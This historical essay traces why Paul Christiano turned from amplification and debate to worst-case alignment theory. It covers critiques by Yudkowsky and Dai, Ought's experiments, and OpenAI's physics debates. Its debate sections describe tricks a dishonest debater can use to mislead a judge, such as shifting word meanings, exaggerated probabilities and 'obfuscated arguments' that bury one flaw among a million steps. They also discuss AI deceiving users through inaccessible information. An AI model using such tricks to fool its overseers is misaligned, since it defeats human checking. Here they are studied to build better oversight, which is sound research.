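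Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about how much human thought the method would require. In an earlier version, as Yudkowsky understood it, trainers would build a million predictors of human behavior and compare them with real people to expel the dishonest ones. He estimated that this could take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of thought, and suspected that every dishonest predictor might require as much again. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. But since their conversation he had become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors, and he now had more hope for verifying models and making them transparent. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one almost certainly was.

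### How much of this was new to Christiano?

At the start of his replies, Christiano called the objections "legitimate difficulties" and said he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. But he thought other approaches faced them too, including MIRI's work on the theory of ideal agents, which seemed to him to put off the main problems. He described his own experience as continuous progress, which is in some tension with his later statement that by early 2018 he thought amplification needed fundamental extra ingredients. The two are compatible if he expected to find those ingredients, and in these replies he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about informed oversight or reliability.

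Yudkowsky's text dates from about the same time as Christiano's doubts, so it could have contributed to them. But Christiano had published an example very similar to the Hessian-free one almost a year and a half earlier. In *capability amplification*, dated 2 October 2016, he imagined workers who live for one day and have never encountered calculus, and asked how they could write a very good textbook on general relativity. A single worker might not be able to understand the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

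In the same post he identified concepts slightly too complicated for any one worker as the most interesting obstacle to amplification, and suggested studying this obstacle with groups of people. So he already wanted experiments on this question before Yudkowsky's critique.

The 2016 post does not prove that Christiano thought of the problem first. He added at least one note to it later, and Yudkowsky says he had pressed these points in two long conversations, but doesn't date them. We can't tell from the published texts whether one man took the idea from the other or both reached it separately.

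Yudkowsky's critique overlaps only partly with Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*. Christiano opened by asking whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that people could never understand, and Yudkowsky's example raises much the same question. But Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with what the workers could invent and how faithfully a model could copy them, not with how people could find out what a model has learned.

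Christiano's account gives little reason to think Yudkowsky changed his mind. When he explained the change to Shah under *My research methodology*, he named Irving as the colleague he had mostly discussed it with and did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had not asked him to abandon the work, either. He thought the scheme could not produce a safe, powerful AI unless it already had one to start from, but he ended by recommending that funders give Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use.

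### The translation example

An objection about translation is a better candidate for an outside cause. Shah remembered it from a comment on Christiano's blog around 2016, but in 2021 he could no longer find the comment. Christiano first remembered discussing the example at a workshop, which he thought was also in 2016, though he wasn't sure. He credited the example to Dai in *universality and security amplification*.

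In the version Shah recalled, each worker knows only one of the two languages. Cutting a French sentence into pieces doesn't help if nobody in the tree knows what any piece means in English. The workers would have to do the learning themselves, as Christiano suggested in 2016, while an ordinary neural network can simply train on pairs of sentences.

The version in Christiano's post starts with someone who can already translate. The French word *avocat* means either "lawyer" or "avocado". A worker who sees only that word can easily resolve the ambiguity by asking whether the sentence concerns a courtroom or a kitchen. But a fluent translator responds to many such cues and can't list them all. Some of this knowledge may be usable only when the translator reads the whole sentence, so it would be lost if no worker were allowed to do that.

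Christiano wanted to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack on the workers answering them. A long message might contain a clever argument that turned a worker against the user, and the same argument would work on every copy of that worker. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions drawn at random would include no such attack, but unsafe assuming it for 10^30.

The appendix to *capability amplification* gives an abstract version of the difficulty. Suppose a person's brain contains a function that answers yes or no to any string of bits, and the only way to use it is to read the person the string, one bit per second. Workers limited to one day each (86,400 seconds) can answer for strings of up to 86,400 bits. Adding workers doesn't raise that limit, because none of them can hear the whole of a longer string.

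How much this matters depends on what f contains. Christiano thought the loss would be harmless if f was random noise. If f held details of human values, a system could still try to avoid disasters and keep people in control without knowing them. But if f contained information about how to make accurate predictions, he wrote, "we may actually be in trouble", because a system without f could lose to one that had it. This is close to his later worry that safe systems would not be competitive. In the comments on Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano thanked Dai for pointing out this impossibility argument and added that he had discussed it a bit in the 2016 appendix. It is unclear whether Dai gave him the argument before he wrote the appendix or sharpened it afterward.

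Christiano had an answer to this objection, whoever raised it first. "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway," he wrote in *universality and security amplification*. Translation quality would fall, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary. He accepted this as long as the system could regain the lost ability by learning from outside sources, including human experts. His main concern was whether a large enough group of these limited workers could still become arbitrarily capable.

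That answer explains how Christiano could know the example for years without treating it as decisive. It made the plan depend on relearning from data, and he later concluded that the search involved in such learning could not be divided among workers in a form a model could imitate. Most plausibly, Dai, perhaps with others, supplied the hard case, and Christiano's own reasoning later ruled out his answer to it.

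Shah gave the early critics more credit. He told Christiano in 2021 that the post on inaccessible information mostly restated the translation objection more clearly and more generally. He is largely right about the obstacle, because in both cases training on data gives a model knowledge that a team of people can't reproduce by dividing up the work.

The two problems have different consequences, though. An amplified system that translates badly is a poor product, and someone who knows both languages can see that, so the translation example shows only that a safe system might lose to its competitors. With inaccessible information, people who use the stronger system anyway might not notice when it deceives them.

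Christiano did not dispute Shah's description. He replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until something shows otherwise. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it with a new one. On this account, the translation example counted against amplification from the start, and his estimate of how much he would have to add to it grew over the years.

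### Wei Dai's later questions

In 2018 Dai applied the translation example to helpfulness. To divide a request among workers without causing harm, someone has to understand what the user means and would object to. People can't fully explain how they do this, just as translators can't fully explain how they translate. Workers who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice their misunderstandings. If they saw larger pieces, a manipulative message could corrupt them. Dai doubted that a system could safely learn to be helpful in this way, or at least he couldn't see how.

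Christiano hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would become more competent as it was scaled up without picking up harmful aims. In his reply to Dai's post, he saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his approach, so he already knew what might make him give it up. But he didn't think Dai's argument was enough, calling the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current best guess about how amplification could work.

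Christiano considered another translation problem more serious. An unsafe system could model how people rate translations and then search for the translation with the highest predicted rating. Christiano wanted a general recipe for turning whatever a line of AI research produced into a safe system that was just as good, and he told Dai that this example might be an insurmountable obstacle to that most ambitious goal. He kept working on the recipe, expecting it to succeed for some lines of research and fail for others.

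The objection closest to the one he gave Shah in 2021 came up in the discussion of Dai's post. Even if enough workers could in principle do anything, a model might have to learn a harder ability before it could gain the one it needs. For example, a system might have to become an expert linguist before it could translate as well as a network trained directly on pairs of sentences. If the best unsafe systems are already at the limit of what training can achieve, the harder ability is out of reach and the safe system falls behind. Dai could see one way to match the network. People could carry out its calculations by hand, each acting as a "human neuron" and ignoring everything they knew about words, but they would then again be running a program they didn't understand.

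Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification. Dai's point was about intermediate abilities and Christiano's later explanation was about the intermediate results of learning, but in both arguments the tree relies on something the trained model can't take in. No earlier objection matches Christiano's explanation as well. The timing is weaker evidence of influence, because the discussion took place in the same year that Christiano says he had already concluded something fundamental was missing.

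Dai had also asked what would happen if a user didn't realize that a resource was valuable. He meant resources broadly, including strategic locations, technologies that take a long time to develop, and reputation. A loyal assistant might neglect such a resource because its user saw no use for it, while a rival's AI acquired it. Dai had understood Christiano to answer that the assistant should follow the user's short-term preferences-on-reflection, meaning what the user would want it to do now if they had thought the matter through.

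When the post on inaccessible information came out in June 2020, Dai asked whether this was a similar problem, and whether preferences-on-reflection might themselves be inaccessible. Christiano agreed on both points. What a person would want on reflection depends on how good the situation really is, which depends on facts people may be unable to check, such as which technologies matter and whether someone is manipulating them. He added that if unsafe systems recognized the value of a resource and safe ones didn't, the attempt to build competitive safe AI would have failed.

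Dai had asked about one important case before Christiano described the general problem under that name. Christiano accepted the resemblance when Dai pointed it out, but did not say the earlier question had led him to the later post. He acknowledged Dai more strongly for the translation example, naming him as the person who had proposed it.

Some of Dai's influence may have left no clear record. *Amplification Discussion Notes* gives highlights from an online chat about amplifying humans between Dai, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. After conversations like this, a participant may remember an idea and forget who suggested it. The critics also had trouble understanding the ideas they were criticizing. Dai found that he had seriously misunderstood one of Christiano's central terms, and told him that his writing was the hardest to understand of anyone he had debated at length online.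 Christiano replied that his thinking often changed while people were engaging with it.

### Critics who came later

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, criticized problem factorization in 2022. He likened the tree of workers to an infinite bureaucracy and argued that people are bad at splitting hard problems into parts that others can solve separately. Christiano had already published both the worst-case method and the ELK report by then, so Wentworth's critique can't have caused the change.

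His argument adds support for Yudkowsky's position on splitting up thought, and it draws on how people work together, which is easier to observe than a bureaucracy inventing Hessian-free optimization. But it is a weaker explanation of Christiano's later worry, because even people who were excellent at dividing problems would face a search whose intermediate results no model could memorize.

The argument about imitation also continued after language models had greatly improved. Christiano told another MIRI researcher that Yudkowsky's view of inexact imitation looked much worse than it had in 2018. He pointed to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a sign that AI systems would do useful work and broadly share people's common-sense judgments of right and wrong well before they became dangerously powerful. The MIRI researcher didn't think Yudkowsky's view looked much worse yet,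 still doubted that harmless reasoners could divide the hardest thinking among themselves without the group becoming dangerous, and thought that little evidence had appeared on either side. Christiano had by then changed direction, and the dispute he had hoped to settle by experiment was unresolved.

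## What did the experiments show, and did they change the plan?

The experiments with people went worse than researchers had hoped, but they began too late to explain Christiano's first doubts about amplification. Ought tested whether people could split hard questions into pieces, and Christiano's team at OpenAI tested whether people could judge debates. The machine experiments published in 2018 had gone well, but they showed little about how people would perform.

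### The machine experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on toy problems. In one, the model gets a rule σ that shuffles 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find the result of 20 shuffles, H asks where 10 shuffles take the item, then where 10 more take it from there, so σ²⁰(x) = σ¹⁰(σ¹⁰(x)). In three other problems, the model must evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, or find the labeled point in a branching network.

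Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the answers it was imitating. This method took modestly more steps than training on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. It was a success because the model learned from a target that kept changing as the model improved, though a program, not a person, split the questions into subquestions.

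The debate experiment on handwritten digits worked much less well when the dishonest debater did not have to name a wrong digit in advance and could change its story during the game. The honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues considered the version with the naming rule closer to a real debate, in which each side has to state an answer first. Both debaters were played by a search procedure rather than trained models. Before each move, it played out 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate them, which came close to perfect play in such a small game.

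Irving and colleagues also built a version for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which is hidden from the judge. They argue in words, and each may reveal a single pixel. If one says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the other might call it a blade of grass, and the first can ask why there is no green just above or below it. In informal games, players who knew the rules found it extremely difficult to lie.

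Language models in 2018 were too weak for debates of this kind, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that people play the part of the models. It argued that research on how people interact with alignment methods should not have to wait for better machine learning.

### Ought's experiments on splitting up questions

By the end of 2018, Ought (2018) had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments. Half used Mosaic, an app in which people answer a question by asking subquestions, and half used Relay, in which people take turns in a shared workspace. In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem.

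*Solving math problems by relay* reports that the groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document and needed all ten minutes of a turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that required no knowledge of the rest of the work, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organizer thought the results didn't support many conclusions, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

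In March 2019, Ought stopped having participants answer questions by splitting them into parts. Participants instead split up the work of judging answers that someone else had produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any task of interesting complexity had required an extremely large tree of sub-questions. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. The change brought the work much closer to debate.

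A typical question was what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, much less than a full review. Two experts had read the whole review, but one of them was trying to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and each went to a new judge, who also had to choose between two experts' answers. Neither expert could misquote the text or lie about where a quotation appeared in it.

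After several months Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 people worked on it for more than two months without answering the main question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies suited only the rules of the game or the style of album reviews. Christiano helped devise a more general one, in which the judge asks the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers and then follows it. Ought thought this and several other strategies were promising, but that none was enough alone.

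To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede everything else, much as debaters do. Language models could not yet replace the participants. A system built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, split compound questions, looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

The last of these experiments used much smaller trees. In the version Ought (2020) described in January, an employee read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, whether or not it was true, and a second person added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole claim counted as false.

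The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. At the settings that worked best, judges using two-level trees accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for someone who rejected every claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. One-level trees reached 65%, so the experiment provided no good evidence that deeper trees help, the result factored cognition most needs.

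The judges also disagreed a lot about whether the same step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps. This matters more as trees grow, because rejecting a single step means rejecting the whole argument. If judges wrongly reject each valid step 10% of the time, independently, they accept a valid five-step argument 59% of the time and a valid 30-step argument only about 4% of the time.

Some mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear (one character was a college graduate), but no short quotation did. The case resembles the translation example, but it is weak evidence against factored cognition because rebuttals in the experiment could contain only quotations. The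 judge might have caught the mistake if the critic had been allowed to explain it.

Ought had already ended these experiments in late 2019. It then built Elicit, which it first described as a tool for people who forecast events using their own judgment. In 2022, when Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing research, Ought explained why it preferred to build a product. In the experiments, choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method, and when one failed, the researchers often could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was too hard. Their findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use, and they could learn more about which tasks mattered from a product with users. They added that as a team they "just like building things".

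Ought kept working on factored cognition after it changed direction. For example, Elicit might split the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into smaller questions, such as whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention one, and what each one says. Ought's *Updates* also lists a later tutorial on factored cognition with language models. So the change of direction is better evidence that the experiments were hard to learn from than that people cannot split thinking into parts.

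As a board member, Christiano was well placed to follow Ought's results, but they don't explain why he went looking for a different algorithm. He dated his conclusion that amplification lacked something fundamental to early 2018, before the relay experiment began. His main worry was about what a network learns from enormous amounts of data, which nobody could test with a short review. The results did leave him without good evidence for one of the program's assumptions.

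### Debates about physics

Christiano was more directly involved in the debates at OpenAI. *Writeup* describes how, in the second half of 2019, he, Barnes and colleagues tried to find rules that would let someone who knows little physics get correct answers from people who know more. At first, debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job market, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and took about an hour over each debate did not reliably find the right answer.

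The team then set a stricter target, which was that judges should choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and that honesty should have a clear advantage. The researchers ran debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules and tried again. This was quick but less controlled than an ordinary experiment. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it.

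Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other argued for a wrong one.

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the problems they had found and the rules they had introduced. These are the main tricks available to a dishonest debater:

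| Trick | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from the weak part of the argument | Both sides list short claims and objections, and the next round covers just one of them |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Use a vague word and change its meaning later | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater |
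| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays points to choose the next topic |
| Claim near certainty for something that is only likely | A scoring rule penalizes overconfidence |

Barnes and colleagues discovered the problem with vague words in a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning was easier to defend when challenged.

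Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. A computer can save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers proposed having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead, or having the debaters replay the debate from that point.

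Probabilities needed a different rule. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate looks better afterward wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored estimates by how much evidence the outcome gave for one debater over the other. Under a logarithmic score, where numbers closer to zero are better, the honest estimate averages about −0.10 and the exaggerated one about −0.18, because the exaggerated estimate scores much worse in the other 2% of cases.

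Online workers recruited as judges were often careless, so the researchers accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. Candidates also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, because a judge who could solve the problems alone could not be used to test debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

The payment rule, like all the others, relies on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's mistake is. As Barnes explained to Filan, the honest debater can then pay to steer the debate toward the mistake, expose it, and win back more than the payment. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument would keep paying and find nothing. The rule is useless if the honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong but doesn't know where.

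In a 2019 debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. A year later, Barnes and Christiano named such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

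They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

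At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because a debater who always could would be able to narrow down the range and factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that nobody can tell which. The same thing happens when the debate moves on to smaller pieces.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could point out that a mistake in a proof about primality should be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. They saw no similar way to expose a flawed argument in physics, where they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

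To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the false answer is right and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two statements the same way.

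A small example in logic shows why this hides the mistake. Let F be false, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater argues for F in two steps:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. If A is true, step 2 is therefore false. If A is false, step 1 is false and step 2 is true. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Step 1 can in turn rest on a new statement B:

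1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Doing the same for the other step gives four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After twenty rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 statements, and still only one is false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000,000 steps and one of them is flawed. If the judge checks 1,000 steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, every step the judge checks is sound, just as it would be in an honest argument. The judge would have to check 500,000 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

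The judge would be much safer with an argument that could fail only if many of its steps were wrong. If 10,000 of the 1,000,000 steps were wrong, checking 1,000 at random would find at least one error more than 99.99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is robust in this way or short enough to check, but they thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

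Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge requires an objector to point to the faulty step, and long honest arguments lose if the objector only has to say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments about physics were also long. In two examples, the honest side already had about 30 claims in each after writing out less than half of the argument tree. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

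Experts might recognize a suspicious argument by its oddly messy approach to a problem. But that intuition comes from having solved many problems, and they may be unable to justify it step by step to someone who hasn't. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and an overseer can't always distinguish this from a good split without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

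The evidence for this was weaker than the argument. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people could win debates with obfuscated arguments. They had written some, looked them over, and decided that someone could become good at it with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The team therefore had a method for constructing such arguments and some convincing examples, but no measured failure rate.

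### From NEXP to MA

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination seemed to extend it from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is at least as large and probably larger. For a problem in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long.

No judge could read such a proof, and without cross-examination a debater could describe parts of it vaguely and fill in the details later to suit the dispute. In cross-examination, the opponent questions earlier copies of the debater. These copies don't know which part is under attack, so they have to give consistent answers about every line. An opponent with unlimited computing power can then go straight to the error, and the judge needs to read only a few lines.

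Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. Moving from NEXP, where proofs can be too long for anyone to write down, to MA therefore limits the judge to conclusions whose proofs a debater can write out in full.

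That removes much of the reason for holding a debate. If a model can write out the whole argument, developers can train another model to imitate a human checker and have it go through every step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever models, even with limited computing power, could find their way through arguments far too large to write out. They now called this hope overly optimistic.

### How much did the debates change?

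Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier, and the 2018 debate paper had listed unlimited computing power among the things its theory left out. They claimed only one new observation, that dishonest debaters can often create the problem in ordinary human debates and make it hard to distinguish from honest play. Christiano later said the failure should have been obvious in advance.

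Christiano published "learning the prior" in July 2020, five months before the report on obfuscated arguments, so the report cannot have prompted it. But the team had already run into the long computation problem in late 2019, which could have made him keener to find an alternative. The problem cannot have been his first reason to look for one, because by about January 2019 he already thought amplification and debate needed additional mechanisms.

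The content of the debates is stronger evidence that the experiments did not start the turn toward worst-case methods. The team had tried a question about the strange behavior of slinkies and dropped it. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but no debater could find a compelling explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect or require debate to work when a debater knows something only from observation. Christiano's main objection was about this kind of knowledge, so it would have remained even if the judges had been right every time.

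Obfuscated arguments undermined debate on questions that people can settle by explicit reasoning, where its researchers had expected it to succeed. This helped to rule out keeping the old methods as parts of imitative generalization, a new method in which people would have used them to read very long notes.

The result also gave the team a reason to stop experimenting with people. Barnes and Christiano wrote that the next problem was how to trust what a model has generalized from data, and that machine learning experiments or theory would probably suit it better. In Barnes's account, the result looks more like a cause of the change. She told Filan that new rules had dealt with the earlier problems but that this one needed a completely different approach. She named Christiano's work on imitative generalization as a step in that direction.

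A researcher who wanted to know how often debate fails would have had good reason to continue experimenting, for example by giving the obfuscated arguments to other physicists and counting the flaws they found. Christiano didn't need that count because he was already inclined to reject a method after one plausible story of failure. He would probably have turned to worst-case methods even without this result, though he might have kept debate as one part of them.

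## Did the departures from OpenAI cause the change?

The departures from OpenAI help explain when Christiano turned to theory full-time, but not why he had come to think that amplification and debate were not enough. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020. By then Christiano had described inaccessible information and published a first attempt to deal with it. He did that work alongside an applied job, though, so he may have held this view for some time before he was free to work on it full-time.

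### Who left, and when

Christiano trained mostly as a theorist, spent some time studying machine learning when he started graduate school, and turned to applied work in 2016. He wanted to help build a team at OpenAI that would apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models.

Irving led this team, called Reflection, before moving to DeepMind, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He was still at OpenAI on 24 April 2019, when *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) listed Reflection as one of four safety teams. Christiano was in charge by the time he wrote *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, apparently in the fall of 2020, so Irving must have left in between.

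The larger group that left at the end of 2020 founded the AI company Anthropic. It included Amodei and Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Christiano left early in 2021 and did not join them.

| Date | Jobs | Christiano's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Christiano turns to applied work | His optimism about amplification perhaps peaks |
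| Early 2018 | Christiano and Irving are both at OpenAI | By his later account, he concludes that amplification lacks something fundamental |
| About January 2019 | No change | He writes that amplification and debate need additional mechanisms |
| April 2019 to fall 2020 | Irving leaves and Christiano takes over the team | He publishes "inaccessible information" and "learning the prior" |
| December 2020 | Amodei, Olah and others leave | He and Barnes describe obfuscated arguments |
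| Early 2021 | Christiano leaves | He publishes the worst-case method in March |
| 27 April 2021 | Christiano announces the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | He continues the same theoretical work |

In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) described ARC as a nonprofit for alignment research. He hoped to hire perhaps two researchers that year, and expected the first hires to do his kind of theory. But he could imagine that working on the theory alone for a while would change his mind about its promise, in which case he would hire for something else.

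Christiano published his agenda a month before he announced ARC, so he seems to have founded it to pursue a plan he already had.

### Christiano's reasons for leaving

Christiano opened a question thread, *AMA*, the day after the announcement and answered questions on 30 April and 1 May. One reader asked whether there was a particular reason so many people had left OpenAI around the same time. Christiano replied that he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He had generally expected to return to that work eventually, and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it for various reasons he didn't list. He said he would probably have moved sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

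He also said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when others did, though there were several important coincidences. Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had left, so he gained less by staying and more by talking to people elsewhere. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the three people he thanked for comments on a draft of *My research methodology*.

Another reason was that the departures had led OpenAI to reorganize its safety work, and Christiano felt this was an unusually good time to change his own team's management as well. He could not say whether it really was, and added that "this might have been a rationalization".

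Christiano's account is fairly believable because he admitted that the departures had influenced him when he could have given only the intellectual reason, and because he doubted one of his own explanations. But he gave this account only a few months after leaving, and he was hesitant to speak for anyone else. The reasons he did not list for OpenAI being a poor fit for theoretical work could have included disagreements with its management, or just the ordinary demands of a company with a product.

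Colleagues have said little in public that would help to check it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, discussed the Anthropic split in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. After readers questioned part of his account, he added that the split was more complicated than he could explain there. The journalist Kelsey Piper later described one reason for such silence, in a May 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. An exit agreement barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who broke it or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

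At least one important witness, Barnes, had been under a non-disparagement agreement. According to a correction in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former employees who might be bound by such agreements, Barnes reported having recently been released and Irving reported never having signed. Such an agreement could keep someone from describing a quarrel with management. It is less likely to have distorted what Barnes said in 2021 about obfuscated arguments, which involved no criticism of OpenAI. There is therefore better public evidence about why these researchers changed their technical views than about why they left OpenAI.

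### What he believed before anyone left

The departures came too late to have changed Christiano's mind. His doubts about amplification and debate were in print while Irving was still at OpenAI, and "learning the prior" came out about five months before the Anthropic group left.

His hiring post is useful because he wrote it for job applicants and had no need to explain a change of direction. He told them that the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers could use the "knowledge" a model acquires in training. This is very close to the problem ARC took up the following year, and he was already presenting it as part of his team's work.

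The claim is harder to dismiss in Irving's case. After he left, Christiano may have talked less often with him, and Irving was less worried and could tolerate a plausible story about how a method might fail. The blunter verdict on amplification in the June 2020 post may well date from after Irving's departure. But this is speculation, and Christiano remembered the departure mainly as something that kept him in management.

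The people around him in 2021 don't seem to have pushed him toward worst-case methods either. When asked where he disagreed with his community, he said his biggest disagreement was probably over whether anyone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looked on paper as if it should simply work. He put the chance at about 50%. He described others as much more doubtful but still excited for him to try.

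Irving's career is another reason to doubt that leaving OpenAI was enough to produce the change. When Filan (2022) asked him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to debate, Irving answered, "I'm still doing that stuff".

In a 2021 reply to Shah in the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he was going back to theory, but definitely not because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. Taken alone, that could seem to contradict all this, since it sounds like a denial that the problems with amplification had anything to do with his return to theory.

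Christiano said he began looking for a different algorithm because of the failure stories he had found. The denial concerns a separate decision, to spend all his time on theory. By his account, he had known for three years that the algorithms weren't ready and had kept doing applied work anyway, so that knowledge could hardly have made him stop in 2021. He had left theory to get applied work started, and that work was now under way.

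He also had not come to think that applied work mattered less. He wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel, and he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only applied work would matter. Even if theory produced a very good algorithm, he expected the applied effort to be far larger in the end. He told Shah that plenty of people thought he had been wrong to leave theory in 2016 and would be wrong to return to it now.

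### When he could act on it

The departures had a much clearer effect on timing. Irving's departure kept Christiano at OpenAI longer, while those of late 2020 made it easier for him to leave. Christiano didn't say how long either effect lasted. If Irving had stayed, Christiano might have started full-time theoretical work in 2020 or even earlier, before the Anthropic group left.

His job had already slowed his theoretical work. In the question thread he said that machine learning requires people to manage their attention and move between tasks, while theory depends more on following one line of reasoning for a long time. Running a team adds more interruptions. His hiring post divided the team's work as follows:

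- 20% went to applying basic alignment methods to the models OpenAI sold access to.
- 60% went to extending existing methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate.
- 20% went to conceptual research and to debates between people.

With seven people on the team, the last share is about 1.4 people's work, and the debates took up some of that. Christiano still published several theoretical posts while at OpenAI, so the job limited his theoretical work but didn't stop it. After he left, he told Shah that if he had stayed in applied work, it might have been a while before he described an algorithm he thought was better than imitative generalization. Now that he was focusing on theory, he expected it to take much less time.

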